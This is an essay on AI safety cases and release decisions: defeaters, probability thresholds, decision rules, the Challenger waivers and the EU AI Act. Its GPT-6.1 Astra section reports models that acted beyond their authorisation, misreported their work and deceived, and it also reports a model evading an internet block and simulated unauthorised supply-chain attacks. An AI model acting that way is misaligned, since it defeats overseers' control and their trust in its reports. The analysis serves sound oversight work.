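Eliminative argumentation measures confidence by the number of doubts removed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes how reviewers challenge the claims, evidence and rules of inference, then challenge the replies until no doubt is left. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) explains the score that some supporters of the method use. A score of 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine of the ten doubts raised, not that the claim has a 90%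 chance of being true.

Under Assurance 2.0, the one open doubt would leave the top claim unsupported. A score of 9|10 better reflects how much work the developer has done but, like 19 out of 20 on a checklist, it does not show how serious the remaining problem is. People can also inflate the score. Some practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed noted that one can often reword an ordinary claim as a doubt, which adds another resolved doubt to the count.

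Some supporters of defeaters think that resolving a doubt only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised it. Others think the developer has earned some additional confidence.

Whether ruling out a doubt should raise confidence in a release depends on whether the earlier estimate already allowed for that doubt. Suppose a regulator thinks Marlow's release has an 80% chance of being safe, a 5% chance of being unsafe because its filter fails in some languages, and a 15% chance of being unsafe for other reasons. If tests rule out the language problem, the chance that the release is safe rises to 80/95, or about 84%. If the regulator had never thought about languages, its estimate should have fallen below 80% when someone raised the problem, and the tests only bring it back to 80%.

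### Two lines of argument

A safety case can also contain two separate arguments for the same claim. Marlow's developer could argue both that Marlow lacks the knowledge to help make a biological weapon and that its safeguards would stop anyone from using such knowledge. Suppose each argument would be enough by itself, each has a 90% chance of having only true premises, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%.

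If two arguments support a claim and the first fails, the second still supports it. The failure should therefore not cause that claim, or the claims that depend on it, to be marked "unsupported", although the claim has lost its backup. Barrett and colleagues note that their results might have been better with several different arguments for one claim.

But the two arguments may share a premise. If both rely on the same experts' account of how someone would make a weapon, and that account has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that at least one argument succeeds cannot exceed 95%.

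A second argument can even make things worse. The software researchers Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 2007 that adding an entirely favourable second argument can lower confidence in a claim. The following example shows one way this could happen. Two demanding tests use the same scoring tool, which has a 10% chance of being faulty and passing everything. When the tool works, safe releases pass each test 30% of the time and unsafe ones pass 3% of the time. Of 10,000 releases, 80% are safe:

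| Scoring tool | Release | Number | Pass the first test | Pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Safe | 7,200 | 2,160 | 648 |
| Works | Unsafe | 1,800 | 54 | 2 |
| Faulty | Safe | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Faulty | Unsafe | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Chance that the release is safe** | | **80%** | **92%** | **88%** |

The first pass raises the chance that a release is safe from 80% to 92%, and the second lowers it to 88%. Two passes on such hard tests suggest that the tool is faulty, which makes the first pass less convincing too.

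Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds to the first:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

C is the claim that the release is safe, and E₁ and E₂ are the two passes. Of all releases that passed the first test, 51.3% also pass the second, compared with 48.9% of the safe ones. The ratio of the safe releases' rate to the overall rate is 0.95, so the second pass slightly lowers the chance that the release is safe. A second test with its own scoring tool would have raised that chance.

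### Objections to numerical confidence

Safety researchers have proposed many other ways to calculate confidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of them, including five based on Bayesian networks, which can represent dependence between claims. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the pair changed the examples published by the methods' inventors and found that all 12 could give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system is ready for use.

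Bloomfield and Rushby think their approach avoids these problems because they check that an argument is sound before assigning probabilities. That order prevents a high number from hiding a gap in the logic. But it does not make the starting values accurate or the premises independent, and the probability that an argument succeeds is still not the probability that a system is safe.

Most practitioners are sceptical as well. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems, in industries such as cars, aviation and defence. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some worried that a regulator would ask them to justify an exact figure, and others that a baseless number could mislead people more than no number would.

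These opinions are limited evidence against the methods, because only two of the 19 interviewees had used a numerical method on a real system, and neither gave a clearly negative opinion. The interviewees also came from the researchers' own professional networks. The interviews are better evidence of what people do. All 19 relied on review by other people, and 12 had used defeaters. One of the 12 said that looking for doubts had revealed about 25 problems, around half of them hard to fix, that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed.

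### New ways to record and weigh doubts

In *Certus*, two of the same researchers replace exact probabilities with words (Diemert and Weber, 2025). They point out that people may misread a confidence of 0.93 as a 7% chance that the system will fail. A developer can instead call its confidence in a claim "high", which might fully cover values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly cover values slightly outside that range. The developer then writes rules for combining these levels, and defeaters can lower the result.

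The effect of a failed premise depends on the rule used to combine confidence levels. One rule that Diemert and Weber provide takes an average, so a premise with "certain" confidence and one with "zero" would average to "medium". Averaging makes sense for two separate pieces of evidence, where one can make up for the other, but it would be wrong for premises that must all hold, because the argument gives no support if one fails. Developers can write a different rule for such steps, such as one that takes the lowest level.

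*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on keeping better records. It draws on a review of 46 papers to set out 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who raised it and why, which part of the system it affects, how the developer responded, what risk remains and whether the matter is closed. For the corrupt file, a card could record that the developer has lost its evidence about Marlow's safeguards, that nobody has found a way through them, and that the experts will repeat their attack before release. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet tested them with users.

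## From the evidence to the release decision

After weighing every failed criterion and recording the remaining doubts, a developer must still decide whether to release the system. That decision depends on both the probability that the system is unsafe and the harm each possible mistake would do. Withholding a safe system deprives people of its benefits, while releasing an unsafe one may do far more harm. A failure that is only weak evidence of danger can therefore justify withholding a system that is probably safe.

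### The threshold for withholding a release

Let p be the probability that the release is unsafe. Let B be the benefit lost by withholding a safe release, and L the net loss from an unsafe one, which is the harm it does minus any good. If withholding counts as zero, the expected value of releasing the system is

(1 − p) × B − p × L.

The developer should release the system only if this is positive, which means that B > p × (B + L). So it should withhold the release if

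p > B / (B + L).

If L equals B, the threshold is 50%, and the developer should withhold the system only if it is probably unsafe. If L is 50 times B, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

On the earlier list of 20 criteria, a system that passed everything had a 1.2% chance of being unsafe, and a system with exactly one failure had a 3.9% chance. With a threshold of 2%, only a full pass permits release, so one failure blocks a system that has a 96% chance of being safe. Of 1,000 systems with one failure, about 961 would be safe and 39 unsafe, so releasing them all would gain 961B and lose 1,950B (39 × 50B).

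In terms of odds, the developer should release the system only if the odds that it is unsafe are below B/L. This shows how many failures on the list the developer should tolerate at different stakes:

| L as a multiple of B | Results that permit release |
|---|---|
| More than 83 | None, not even a full pass |
| 25 to 83 | A full pass |
| 7.4 to 25 | At most one failure |
| 2.2 to 7.4 | At most two failures |

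For this list, a conjunctive rule gives the right answer only in the second row. At lower stakes it blocks systems the developer should release, and at higher stakes it allows the release of systems that need more evidence first.

### Estimating the benefit and the loss

L is an average over all the possible outcomes of an unsafe release. Suppose such a release has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise does as much good as a safe one. For L to be 50 times B, the harm from the catastrophe would have to be about 25,500 times B. A developer that thinks the catastrophe would be worse than this should use a threshold below 2%.

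B depends on how long the developer withholds the system. Suppose Marlow would be useful for a year, B is its benefit over that year, and two more months of testing would show for certain whether it is safe. If Marlow is safe, waiting loses only a sixth of B. With L still at 50 times B, the threshold for waiting is about 0.3%, so even passing all 20 criteria would not justify skipping the extra tests. But if the developer would learn nothing and fix nothing in those two months, it would face the same decision afterward.

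Short delays can also give a developer time to reduce the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place.

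The developer may also bear only part of the loss. If the public would suffer nine-tenths of L, a developer that counts only its own share would put the loss at 5B and use a threshold of 17%. It would then release a system that fails two of the 20 criteria, which has a 12% chance of being unsafe. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold, or for the law to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

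Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but the developer often needs to know only whether the chance that a release is unsafe is above or below the threshold, which is 2% at these stakes. The estimates given earlier put that chance between 5% and 20% before Marlow failed the documentation criterion, and between 10% and 60% afterward. Both ranges are entirely above 2%. The missing documents therefore did not change the decision, because the developer already had reason to withhold Marlow.

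### Any failure blocks the release

Developers rarely calculate a threshold for each release and more often follow a rule. The conjunctive rule, which requires a system to pass every criterion, is the most predictable because everyone knows in advance what will stop a release. Executives facing a launch date also have little room to argue for an exception. The rule works best for systems that could do great harm, when there are only a few tests, each test is accurate, and each measures a necessary condition for release.

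The main drawback of a rule that allows no exceptions is that it delays safe systems. With the list of 20 criteria, it blocks 64% of safe systems. The developer then has a strong incentive to drop or loosen the criteria that its systems are most likely to fail, which can leave only criteria that all its systems pass.

In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. His suspicion is not evidence that a model was about to fail on persuasion, and a developer can have good reasons to remove a criterion. Such changes are easier to trust if the developer makes them before testing the next model and explains what else protects against the risk.

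### A weighted score

A weighted score adds up the evidence from all the criteria and compares the total with a limit. If the criteria are independent, the best weights are the decibans introduced earlier, because adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

Take the earlier list with 19 weaker criteria and a strong one, which half of unsafe releases fail but only 1% of safe ones. A 10% chance of being unsafe gives a starting score of −9.5. Failing a weaker criterion adds 4.8 and passing it subtracts 0.5, while failing the strong one adds 17 and passing it subtracts 3. If L is 40 times B, the limit is 10 × log₁₀(1/40), or −16:

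| Result | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 passed | −21.7 | Release |
| One weaker criterion failed | −16.4 | Release |
| Two weaker criteria failed | −11.2 | Withhold |
| Only the strong criterion failed | −1.7 | Withhold |

A conjunctive rule would block the second system unnecessarily, and a rule that allowed any one failure would wrongly release the fourth. Using the score leads to the right decision on both systems, so it is the best rule when the criteria differ greatly in importance and the developer has good data on each.

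Developers seldom have such data, and small errors can change the result. The second system would have been over the limit if failing a weaker criterion had a likelihood ratio of 3.4 instead of 3. Someone who wants a release to go ahead may therefore find it easier to dispute a weight than to deny a failure.

Points that don't come from likelihood ratios are even riskier, because excellent documentation could make up for an agent that wrecks customers' systems. Likelihood ratios would prevent this, at least if the tests had shown for certain that a necessary condition was missing, because the ratio for that failure would be infinite and no number of passes could offset it.

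### Review with power to grant exceptions

Under the third rule, a failure stops the release until reviewers have investigated it, and they may then grant an exception. Most large developers' frameworks contain a similar rule. It works best when reviewers can find out why the system failed, because a broken test or a missing page about the project's history should not block the release of a safe system.

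The drawback is that the outcome depends on the reviewers, who may be colleagues of the people who built the system. Suppose that 10,000 releases are checked against the original list of 20 criteria, L is 50 times B, and reviewers consider every release that fails at least one criterion. Careful reviewers grant exceptions to 60% of the safe releases they consider and 5% of the unsafe ones. Reviewers under pressure grant exceptions to 90% of the safe releases and 20% of the unsafe ones.

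| Rule | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any failure blocks | 3,226 | 39 | 1,276B |
| Careful review | 6,690 | 87 | 2,340B |
| Review under pressure | 8,423 | 231 | −3,127B |

Careful review is much better than the conjunctive rule. Review under pressure is worse than never releasing anything, even though the pressured reviewers still reject 80% of the unsafe systems they see. In this example, exceptions do more good than harm only if reviewers approve safe systems at least eight times as often as unsafe ones.

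A developer could combine the rules by sending most failures to review but blocking release if the system fails any of a few necessary conditions, unless the test itself was faulty.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within the scope of its task and authorisation, or in how it told users about the work it had done.

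Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. In tests, the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used external tools when doing so was unsafe, and misreported what it had and had not done. Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. The decision did not concern the model that got round a block on internet access during training on 20 September.

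GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A plausible reason is that a model trained to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Under a weighted score, the gain in persistence could have offset the other two results, but OpenAI did not allow this.

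The first area is close to Marlow's criterion on unauthorised actions, so the failure gave a reason to think the release would be unsafe, as well as removing a reason to call it safe. Failure in the second area makes failure in the first worse, because users who get a false account of a model's work are less likely to notice that it has acted without authorisation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison suits a necessary condition, but outsiders do not know how often the model failed.

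OpenAI also turned out to lose fairly little by withholding the model. It planned to keep the underlying model for further training and to study the causes of the problems, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Users therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than they would have for an October launch. Because the loss was so small, OpenAI could reasonably have withheld the model on fairly weak evidence, though in September it could not be sure how long the repairs would take.

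OpenAI did not publicly define the two areas when it announced the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had to infer what "scope and authorisation" meant. He welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight of such choices. Baronchelli pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the failure rates and the level OpenAI required, nobody outside the company can tell how far the model fell short.

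OpenAI publishes much more about models it releases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of GPT-6.1 Astra. In late November, the recent updates on its *Deployment safety* page included a document on GPT-6.1 Terra but none on GPT-6.1 Astra. If developers publish test results only for models they release, outsiders can't learn which results are bad enough to stop a release.

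The documents for the successor leave the same question open. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is a weakness in one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report its work better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, or OpenAI may have relied on the stronger monitoring it had added by then. The missing figures for GPT-6.1 Astra would help show which explanation is right.

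OpenAI's guide for developers suggests that balancing persistence with asking permission is still difficult. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. The guide offers prompts that tell the model to continue when its assumptions are reasonable and reversible, but to check before doing anything irreversible.

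It is also unclear how consistently OpenAI applies its standard. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected the results. Both findings can be accurate, since the tests differed, but they don't explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over problems with scope.

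### The Challenger waivers

NASA's managers repeatedly faced a failed criterion in 1985 and let the launch go ahead each time. On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan's Rogers Commission investigated the accident and traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping, but they failed on that unusually cold morning.

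The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but engineers had found damage after several earlier flights. In July 1985, after an especially bad case, the manager of the booster project placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which barred any flight until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The commission found that NASA had no system to make sure that all levels of management considered such waivers, and that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of the seals.

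Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had returned safely from seven flights with damaged O-rings in these joints. If such damage carried a 5% chance of disaster per flight, there was still a 70% chance that all seven would return safely. Someone who thought that danger was 50% likely to be real before the flights should still have thought it 41% likely afterward. The managers treated the flights as strong evidence that the criterion was unnecessary, even though each flight had also shown that the seals did not work as designed.

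Those flights also gave little evidence about a launch in the cold. All four earlier launches with joints below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer launches. The evening before the accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous launch. Their charts left out the flights without damage, which made the effect of temperature hard to see. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

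In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that each problem NASA accepted became the standard for judging the next, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Waivers were a normal, documented procedure, and engineers analysed the damage each time before accepting it, so she rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. If she is right, honest reviewers who follow the procedure can still grant one bad exception after another.

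Challenger is a single case that became famous because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often waivers are mistakes. But it suggests that developers can make waivers less dangerous by having each one expire, requiring new evidence to renew it, and showing the people who approve a release every earlier waiver for the same criterion. An AI developer that releases a system despite a failed criterion should stay cautious even after several months without problems, as NASA should have done after its earlier successful flights.

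### Burden of proof under the EU AI Act

Robert Lund, a vice-president at Thiokol, told the commission that his company had found itself trying to prove that the launch would fail, when it normally had to prove that the shuttle was ready. The engineers' evidence was too weak to prove that the launch would fail. When the evidence can show neither safety nor danger, the decision depends on which of the two has to be proved.

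A law can put this burden on the developer without presuming that a system is dangerous. The EU AI Act does so for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can show that they comply in different ways:

- Under Article 40, a provider that meets an official European standard, known as a harmonised standard, benefits from a presumption that it complies with the obligations the standard covers.
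- Until such a standard exists, Article 55 lets a provider rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance.
- A provider that follows neither must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the European Commission assesses.

Suppose Marlow falls under these rules and its developer does not follow one testing measure in the code. The developer cannot cite that measure as evidence of compliance, but it can still meet its obligation by showing that a different test examines the same risk equally well. Otherwise, the Commission may conclude that the developer has broken the law, whether or not Marlow is safe to release.

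The presumption for those who follow a standard is also limited. It is a presumption of compliance, not safety, and it covers only the obligations that the standard addresses.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has high-impact capabilities unless the provider can show otherwise. This presumption brings extra duties but does not imply that the model is unsafe. Article 93 separately lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it.

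Putting the burden on providers makes sense because they have the models and test records and can usually investigate a doubt more cheaply than a regulator can. The disadvantage is that a provider with an unusual but sound approach has to build its own argument for compliance, while a competitor can take much of its argument from the code.
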